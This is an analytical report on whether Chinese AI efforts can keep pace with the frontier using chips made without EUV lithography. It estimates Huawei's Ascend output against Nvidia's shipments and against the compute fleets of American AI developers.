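# Can China compete at the frontier of AI with chips made without EUV lithography?

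## What would it mean for chips made without EUV to be enough?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the method used to print the most advanced computer chips, including those that American companies use to train and run their AI models. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China, so Chinese factories print their best chips with older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The leading Chinese manufacturer is SMIC, a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. Its best-known AI customer is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to chips from the American designer Nvidia.

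People who ask whether chips made without EUV are good enough for China to compete in AI often mean different things by "compete." They may mean training a model as strong as the best American one at the same time, catching up with it half a year later, or running a capable model for Chinese offices and ministries. The first takes far more computing power than the second. Putting numbers on these goals requires some background on how factories print chips and how analysts count them.

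### How light prints a chip

A chip consists of many patterned layers on a silicon wafer. To print a layer, a lithography machine projects light through a mask that carries the pattern. As ASML's *Lithography principles* explains, the optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive surface, and the machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Etching and deposition turn the image into physical structures, and the process repeats for the next layer.

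ASML gives the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 · λ / NA

Here CD is the feature size, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and reach an NA of 1.35. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, an NA above 1 is possible only because the light passes through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which is why the technique is called "immersion" lithography. The formula then gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. For a row of parallel lines, this is the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. The limit in real factories is slightly higher. The chip industry's shared forecast, ITRS's *Lithography*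 (2011), put it at a half-pitch of 40 nm for a single exposure, or one line every 80 nm.

The finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip are about 40 nm apart. To print them with DUV light, a factory has to use multipatterning. It can split the dense pattern into sparser ones and print and etch them in turn, so that the lines of one fall into the gaps of another. Alternatively, it can print sparse lines once, coat their sides with a thin film and strip away the original lines, leaving two narrow walls in place of each one. Repeating this process doubles the density again. For layers of small holes, ITRS (2015) assigned double patterning to pitches between 100 and 72 nm, and triple or quadruple patterning to anything tighter. Every extra pass takes machine time, adds a chance of defects and has to line up with the previous one to within a nanometre or two.

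EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists a resolution of 13 nm for the standard machines, fine enough to print those 40 nm-pitch wires in one exposure. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that a 7 nm chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV alone, compared with nine with EUV.

DUV machines print most of the layers on chips that use EUV, and EUV users also resort to multipatterning for the finest layers. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), the successor to the older industry forecast, concludes that the choice of method depends on the layer, the yield (the share of dies that work) and the cost. So there is no single feature size at which a factory without EUV has to stop. It can make even 5 nm-class chips with DUV by adding more passes, but this raises the cost. Whether that added cost amounts to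 a limit is one of the main disputes about the export controls.

"7 nm" and "5 nm" are names for process nodes, or generations of manufacturing process. Nothing on a 7 nm chip need measure 7 nm. The name does not identify the light either, since ASML sells EUV machines for 7 nm production while SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips with DUV. SMIC's own labels, N+2 and N+3, are no more informative. Transistor density is a better guide. The research organisation Epoch AI puts N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million. (Epoch AI describes N+3 as a 7 nm node in one place and as a 5–7 nm-class process in another, which gives an idea of how loose the labels are.)

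### The parts of an AI chip

The product sold as an AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic dies do the calculations. Stacks of memory dies beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold a lot of data and deliver it quickly. Both rest on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of tiny wires that connect them. A single logic die can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

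Large dies are harder to make in a factory with many defects, because one flaw can ruin the whole die. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. This is probably why Huawei built its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, from two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, whereas its predecessor used two of about 665.

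Memory matters because logic dies sit idle when data arrives too slowly. Inference, the running of a trained model, is limited by the chip's arithmetic rate during prefill, when the model reads the prompt. During decode, the model writes the answer piece by piece and has to fetch its weights (the numbers that training produced) from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. A country with plenty of logic dies can therefore still be short of useful AI chips if it lacks enough fast memory.

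### Counting computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Analysts measure training runs in FLOP and chips in FLOP per second. To add up chips of different makes, they use the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's peak rate of 1,979 trillion per second. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real workload achieves.

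Take 1,000 Ascend 950 chips, each with a peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. On paper they amount to 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,979, or about 505 H100e. Suppose they spend 30 days (2.6 million seconds) on one training run at 40% utilisation. They perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

If poor software or slow connections cut utilisation to 30%, the total falls to about 0.78 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the fleet still counts as 505 H100e.

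This weakness of the unit tends to make Chinese chips look better than they are. On paper, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, comes close to an H100. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the 910C performs only 60% as well as the H100. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to perform worse in use than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

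### The controls, in order

The restrictions cover the machines that make chips, the finished chips, and the memory that goes into them.

- **2019: EUV machines.** The Dutch government had licensed ASML in 2018 to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, SMIC according to press reports. Washington lobbied hard against the sale, as Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* recounts. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch did not renew it.
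- **October 2022: AI chips and tools.** The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) also set out licence requirements for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including logic chips with modern, non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm and below.
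- **October 2023: an update.** The department revised and reinforced both sets of rules, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Late that year Dutch licence requirements for the newer DUV immersion machines took effect, and by September 2024 they covered two older models as well.
- **December 2024: HBM.** Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on high-bandwidth memory and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

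The Dutch rules on DUV came late enough for Chinese buyers to stock up. According to Tom's Hardware, they bought an estimated 70% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, but a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or even servicing chip machines there, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported in November that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

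### Which chips count as made in China

Chinese companies may sell chips that China cannot make itself. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules bar TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, but Huawei obtained them through a shell company. McGuire estimates that it got nearly three million over 2023 and 2024. Huawei also built up a large stock of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect.

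Strictly domestic output means AI chips whose logic dies and memory both come from Chinese factories. It is considerably smaller than what Chinese designers sell. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The total is the right measure of what Chinese developers can do this year, but because stockpiles run out, only strictly domestic output shows what China could sustain without EUV and foreign parts. Neither figure includes Nvidia chips, whether Chinese companies import them or rent them abroad.

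### Three standards of "enough"

The most demanding standard is parity, which means that a Chinese developer matches the largest American efforts at the same time. The comparison is with all the computing power that one such American company uses for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million), up from 384,000 a year earlier. On these estimates, a fleet equal to OpenAI's at the end of 2024 would have been less than a quarter the size of OpenAI's a year later.

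A looser standard is close following, which means staying less than about a year behind. This takes much less computing power than parity because the frontier is growing quickly. The computing power in a frontier training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to McGuire. A developer who repeats the leader's run twelve months later, with the same methods, therefore needs 1/4.2, or 24%, of what the leader is using by then. At a lag of seven months, the share is 43%. Better methods and training on the outputs of stronger models reduce it further. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Chinese developers have thus mostly met this standard, but not on Chinese chips alone, and they still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

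The last standard is domestic service, which means having enough computing power to run capable models for China's own people, companies and state. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that the controls were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair its chip industry, and it gave battlefield decisions and surveillance as examples of its concerns. Domestic service is relevant to these aims because an army or a police force can run such systems on a small part of a country's chips, without having the world's best model. McGuire describes a broader aim, to maximise the American lead by hindering China's ability to develop or run AI at scale. Parity and close following are the natural tests of that aim.

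The same production figure can be too low for parity but enough for following closely. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, including chips with foreign parts. OpenAI alone added the equivalent of about 1.36 million during 2025. Even if a single Chinese laboratory received every Ascend chip made in 2026, it would gain less than OpenAI did the year before, and in practice many buyers share them, so production clearly falls short of parity. Whether it is enough to follow closely is harder to judge, because part of OpenAI's fleet serves customers and a follower could manage with fewer chips.

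Suppose that 500 million people in China each use 10,000 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). If the model uses 40 billion of its weights for each token, at roughly two operations per weight, the daily total is 4 × 10²³ FLOP. One H100e at only 10% utilisation, a low figure that allows for slow memory, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so serving these users would take about 23,000 H100e. Even if busy hours require three times as many, that is less than a tenth of Huawei's output for the year.

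These inputs are round-number assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can use far more tokens than a person chatting. If each user needed a hundred times as many tokens, the requirement would rise to 2.3 million H100e, and the same output would be too small for domestic service as well. McGuire expects a similar shortfall, arguing that Chinese demand is growing exponentially while production grows only linearly. But unmet demand alone is a poor test of whether a country has enough chips. McGuire also says Nvidia can barely keep up with demand in the United States, yet AI companies there serve very large numbers of users.

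## How much computing power does a frontier AI effort use?

AI companies rarely disclose how many chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the fullest public estimates, which cover five American developers and count the chips each one uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to larger companies and get only a share of their parents' chips. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models and mostly uses data centres that SpaceX owns.

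Median estimates, in thousands of H100e:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 615 | 551–700 |

The medians for the five add up to about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later. The ranking is shaky, since the intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap almost entirely. (For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000 in its notes on method.)

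Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of this capacity and that the five developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and other uses. A country's total stock of chips therefore overstates what its best AI developer can use, in China as in the United States.

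### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, to allow time for installation. An installed H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. Because newer chips provide more computing power per watt, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electricity use tripled. Its computing power rose from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two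 years later.

The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only the computing equipment. Epoch AI thinks they most likely do, but gives a 10% chance that they also include cooling and the rest of the building, which would lower the 2025 estimate to just over a million H100e. Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the power-based estimate. The gap is wider for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e instead of 384,000. The spending method therefore implies that OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.2-fold in 2025 rather than 4.5-fold.

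The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo from its competitor OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with the memo unless Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid much less for its chips. Both are plausible, and Anthropic makes heavy use of Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI separately found about 470,000 H100e at one Amazon campus in Indiana, probably all for Anthropic, so a total above a million H100e is believable.

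Epoch AI can estimate how many chips Google and Meta own, but it is harder to estimate how much of that computing power goes to their frontier AI work. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had about 3.4 million of them running. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch AI largely had to guess how much of each half goes to DeepMind's models, and its guesses add up to 46% of the total. Meta also splits its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, but it has not published the proportions. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at two campuses near Memphis, which Epoch AI can track through company filings and satellite images.

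### Experiments, final runs and customers

Apart from inference, a developer uses its chips for final training runs, which produce the models it releases, and for research. Research covers all other computing before a release: running trials at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training whole models that the developer never releases.

The clearest breakdown is of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Using press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 through March 2025. The largest was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values near the middle (65,000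 chips, 120 days, $2), that run cost about $370 million. Together, the final runs cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the spending on research and training.

Inference has since taken a larger share at OpenAI. In 2025 the company split its computing power about evenly between serving its roughly one billion users and research and development (R&D), which includes the final training runs. Epoch AI's figures imply that R&D had around 900,000 H100e at the end of the year. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D, spending an estimated $4.1 billion on computing for it in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, even though sales were growing very fast, and most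 went to developing new models.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who calls experiments essential before a long and costly run because the developer needs to know that the method works. Grok 4 may be an example of what happens otherwise. According to the same article, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method. GPT-5's final run was itself smaller than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI points out, even though OpenAI's R&D computing bill was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year. Judging OpenAI's effort by its final runs alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that it was shrinking.

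### The same pattern at two Chinese companies

Until January 2026, the only evidence on final runs came from OpenAI. Then two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on computing for R&D. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared that spending with the cost of the final runs for the models each company released. To estimate that cost, Denain and Wu estimated the number of calculations in each run, divided it by the number a chip completes in an hour, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rental price.

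| Company | Period | R&D computing bill | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

At $2 an hour per H100, MiniMax could rent about 8,000 of them for a year with its budget, and Z.ai about 12,000. So the pattern holds at companies with a small fraction of OpenAI's resources.

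The exact shares are less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind those models. The shares are also measured in dollars, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, between jobs or after failures.

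A follower may need fewer experiments than a leader because it can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' outputs, or simply benefit from knowing that something is possible. If so, final training runs should make up a larger share of its R&D spending. This is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

### How large the largest runs have become

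The largest training run on public record is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used in frontier language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. This is slightly faster than the 4.2-fold annual growth since 2018 that McGuire uses. At fivefold growth, a developer who repeats the leader's run a year later needs 20% of the computing power the leader is using by then, rather than the 24% implied by McGuire's figure.

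If the trend had continued from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest training run of December 2026 would be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has done such a run, because there has been little data on closed models since early 2025, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A leading company can also go a generation without a larger run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Estimates can be very loose even for well-known models. Epoch AI used a range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, and for OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, a factor of a hundred. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI may infer a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a rough list of large models, but the method assumes that computing power determines capability, so its estimates can't be used to test whether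 that is true or to show that a Chinese model achieved more with less compute.

A developer with fewer chips could compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Frontier runs have already lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months is not worth doing, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. At equal utilisation, a follower with a third of the leader's chips could repeat a three-month run in nine months, while one with a tenth would need two and a half years.

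### One run or a sustained effort

Suppose a developer wants to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's. In the 16-bit arithmetic that Denain and Wu assume for most training, an H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit rate. With 200,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ / (200,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 7.2 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 84 days. That is the same amount of work as 46,000 H100s would do in a full year, less than 3% of what OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do in that time.

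If the developer works as OpenAI does, and final runs take a tenth of the R&D budget, R&D needs about 460,000 H100s throughout the year. If inference takes as much again, the total is around 920,000, or 20 times what the final run alone required. This assumes a dollar buys the same amount of computing in every use, which is only roughly true. A year later, the frontier run may be five times larger.

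Having enough chips for one training run is therefore a much weaker test than having enough to sustain an effort. A government could gather enough chips to train a single impressive model and still lack the computing power to find the methods for the next one, or to serve the first one widely. But OpenAI's proportions are probably too strict a standard for a follower. Using MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs lowers the R&D requirement from 460,000 H100s to about 200,000, and a developer who copies well might manage with less. Following the frontier closely takes more computing power than one run but less than a full frontier programme, and there isn't enough evidence to say exactly how much.

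### OpenAI as a yardstick

OpenAI is a natural benchmark because its computing capacity is the best documented. It had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and has added more since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about triple what it spent in 2025, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that its capacity will reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. If its capacity grows three- to fourfold in 2026, OpenAI would have 5 to 7 million H100e. The increase alone would be four to six times Huawei's expected output for the year.

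Anthropic's computing power may be growing faster than OpenAI's. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, while OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. Spending somewhat overstates the growth in chips, though. Anthropic's spending that quarter included $5 billion for short-term capacity, at much higher prices than under long contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese business news report on Anthropic's filing.

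The best public evidence on OpenAI's largest training run is still GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed a range of cluster sizes and training durations for it, which imply 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more. Grok 4's run reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so that is a cautious minimum for what a leading American lab can do in late 2026. Ten times as much would be in line with the trend.

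## How much AI computing power does China make without EUV?

Huawei accounts for most of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips, and outside analysts follow it more closely than they follow its Chinese rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide about 880,000 H100e of computing power, compared with 23 million H100e from the 5.9 million chips Epoch expects Nvidia to ship that year. Huawei's output would be a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Many Ascend chips contain foreign parts, and excluding those chips lowers the 2026 total to about 500,000 H100e.

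### Huawei's output in 2025

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting AI chips combines estimates from several analysts, which differ widely. The investment research firm Bernstein put Huawei's 2025 output at 350,000 Ascend 910Bs and 350,000 of the newer 910Cs. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. The highest and most detailed estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), is 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs.

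Epoch AI gave that estimate the most weight because of its detail, and settled on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. Together they come to 530,000 H100e (90% interval 450,000 to 620,000), up from 180,000 in 2024. Bernstein's numbers would give only about 400,000 H100e at the same ratings. That is below the interval, so the interval is probably too narrow.

### Rebuilding the 2026 estimate

The AI chips Huawei is making in 2026 are the 910C and two versions of the Ascend 950. The 910C can perform up to about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 128 gigabytes (GB) of HBM, which delivers about 3.2 terabytes (TB) per second. Both 950s use the same smaller logic dies, which reach 1,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and twice that with less precise 4-bit numbers.

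The 950PR and 950DT differ in memory. The 950PR, which Huawei designed for prefill, has 128 GB with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second. Epoch AI thinks this memory is probably close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind found in phones and laptops. The 950DT has 144 GB of HBM (96 GB in a smaller version) with a bandwidth of 4 TB per second, comparable to an H100's.

On its 8-bit rate, a 950 is worth 0.505 H100e. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares the 16-bit rates instead, which gives 780 / 989, or 0.789. Multiplying these ratings by the number of chips reproduces the total:

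| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.789 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | about 880,000 |

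The average Ascend chip in this mix has 0.59 H100e of computing power, while Nvidia's 2026 chips average 3.9, nearly seven times as much. Nvidia also makes about four times as many chips.

Huawei's output grows by almost 90% in chips between 2025 and 2026 but only by about two-thirds in H100 equivalents, because the newer 950 rates lower than the 910C. McGuire noticed this lower rating in Huawei's published plans and took it as a possible sign that the company was struggling to make advanced chips in China.

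The size of the drop depends on the number format. At best, a 910C does 8-bit floating-point work at its 16-bit speed, which makes it worth 0.39 H100e for such work and lowers the 2026 total to about 710,000. The choice of format also explains why Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* ranks the 950PR more favorably, between the H100 and its successor, the H200. The 950PR matches the H100's arithmetic speed only if its 4-bit rate is compared with the H100's 8-bit rate.

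The number of chips is less certain than the ratings. The 750,000 950PRs are a production target that Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, but this is limited confirmation because that figure is also Huawei's expectation. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026. That is close to the estimated two-thirds increase in H100e, although the forecast is based on orders that Huawei still had to fill.

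### Taking out the foreign parts

Huawei got its nearly three million TSMC logic dies through a shell company, which Epoch AI names as Sophgo. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two. By SemiAnalysis's counts, the chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed, so the TSMC dies could have been enough for all of them. McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues think SMIC made some of them, and expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026. Either way, the 800,000 chips Huawei made in 2025 are poor evidence of what SMIC's production lines can do.

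The memory in those chips was also foreign. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone sent 11.4 million stacks of HBM to China. Seven million of these went in December 2024, between the announcement of the US controls and when they took full effect. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

Epoch AI uses this stockpile to estimate how many 910Cs Huawei can still make in 2026. It assumes Huawei received 80% of the stacks, which at 16 GB each hold about 166 million GB. If a fifth of the packages failed, production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate. Memory smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stockpile, leaving enough for another 150,000 and bringing the total to the 430,000 in the table.

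Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are guesswork. They are based on unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly sold HBM to China. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this trade had stopped. If no smuggled memory reached Huawei in either year, its 2026 output would fall from 880,000 to about 720,000 H100e.

Strictly domestic output does not depend on any of this, because it excludes all the 910Cs and the 950DTs with smuggled memory. What remains is 990,000 Ascend 950s:

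(750,000 + 240,000) × 0.505 ≈ 500,000 H100e

That is about 2.2% of Nvidia's output for the year. It is less computing power than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers, was using at the end of 2025 (615,000 H100e), but more than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2024 (384,000 H100e).

The dies in these chips are very likely Chinese, because SMIC makes the 950PR on its N+3 process and the dies that TSMC supplied were for the older 910 series. The origin of the 950PR's memory is less clear. Epoch AI infers from the memory's speed, and from a picture that purportedly shows the chip, that it is not HBM. It names the Chinese manufacturer CXMT as a plausible supplier because CXMT was already making LPDDR in volume. Tom's Hardware describes the 950's memory as HBM that Huawei developed with CXMT. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip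 reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says that Huawei designs the memory itself but has revealed little about its production. If the 950PR's memory is foreign, strictly domestic output would shrink to the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. These are equivalent to 121,000 H100e, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output measured by arithmetic and 1.4% measured by memory bandwidth.

For 2025 the same subtraction leaves almost nothing, since Epoch AI treats practically all of that year's memory as foreign. Yet in June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, but China could hardly have made 200,000 of those with almost no HBM of its own. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of chips with Chinese logic dies, whatever their memory.

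Even a fully Chinese Ascend chip may be used in a system that contains foreign-made chips. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei had TSMC make its server processors and the switches that link its AI chips, again through shell companies. H100e counts don't include these parts.

### What the other counts measure

McGuire set out two scenarios in December 2025. Both count finished Huawei chips regardless of where the parts came from, and both assume production volumes instead of modeling the supply chain. The aggressive scenario has Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Their combined computing power would equal 5% of Nvidia's in the first year, 4% in the second and 2% in the third. The median scenario has half as many chips, which puts Huawei at less than 3% of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 1% by 2027. With the ratings used above, the two scenarios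 for 2026 come to about 1.3 million and 650,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's estimate lies between them.

McGuire presents the aggressive scenario for 2025, 800,000 chips, as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number three months earlier. McGuire seems to have misread their article, crediting it with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The article's similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, is for 2026 and covers only what Huawei could build with Chinese HBM. The aggressive scenario is therefore close to a central estimate. Nvidia's lead is large enough to remain even so, but McGuire's margin for error is smaller than it appears.

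Patel and colleagues also estimated how many chips Huawei could make in 2026 if logic dies were the only limit. They got more than five million 910Cs, or about 3.9 million H100e, which is 17% of Nvidia's output. By this estimate, Chinese factories could produce enough dies for these chips, but most of the dies would have no HBM. The article predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million is higher mainly because half of those chips are 950PRs, which have slower memory. Patel and colleagues had excluded such chips, which they considered unsuitable for leading language models and for serving models at large scale.

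According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, JP Morgan's analysts expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with the equivalent of 600,000 to 650,000 dies of 700 square millimetres in 2025, and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. An Ascend 950 contains about 800 square millimetres of logic, so the 2026 supply would be enough for roughly 720,000 of them, compared with 1.07 million in Epoch AI's mix. This conversion slightly understates how many Huawei could make because smaller dies have better yields, and the forecast dates from 2025, before the 950 went into production. The comparison still suggests that 500,000 H100e of strictly domestic output may be on the high side.

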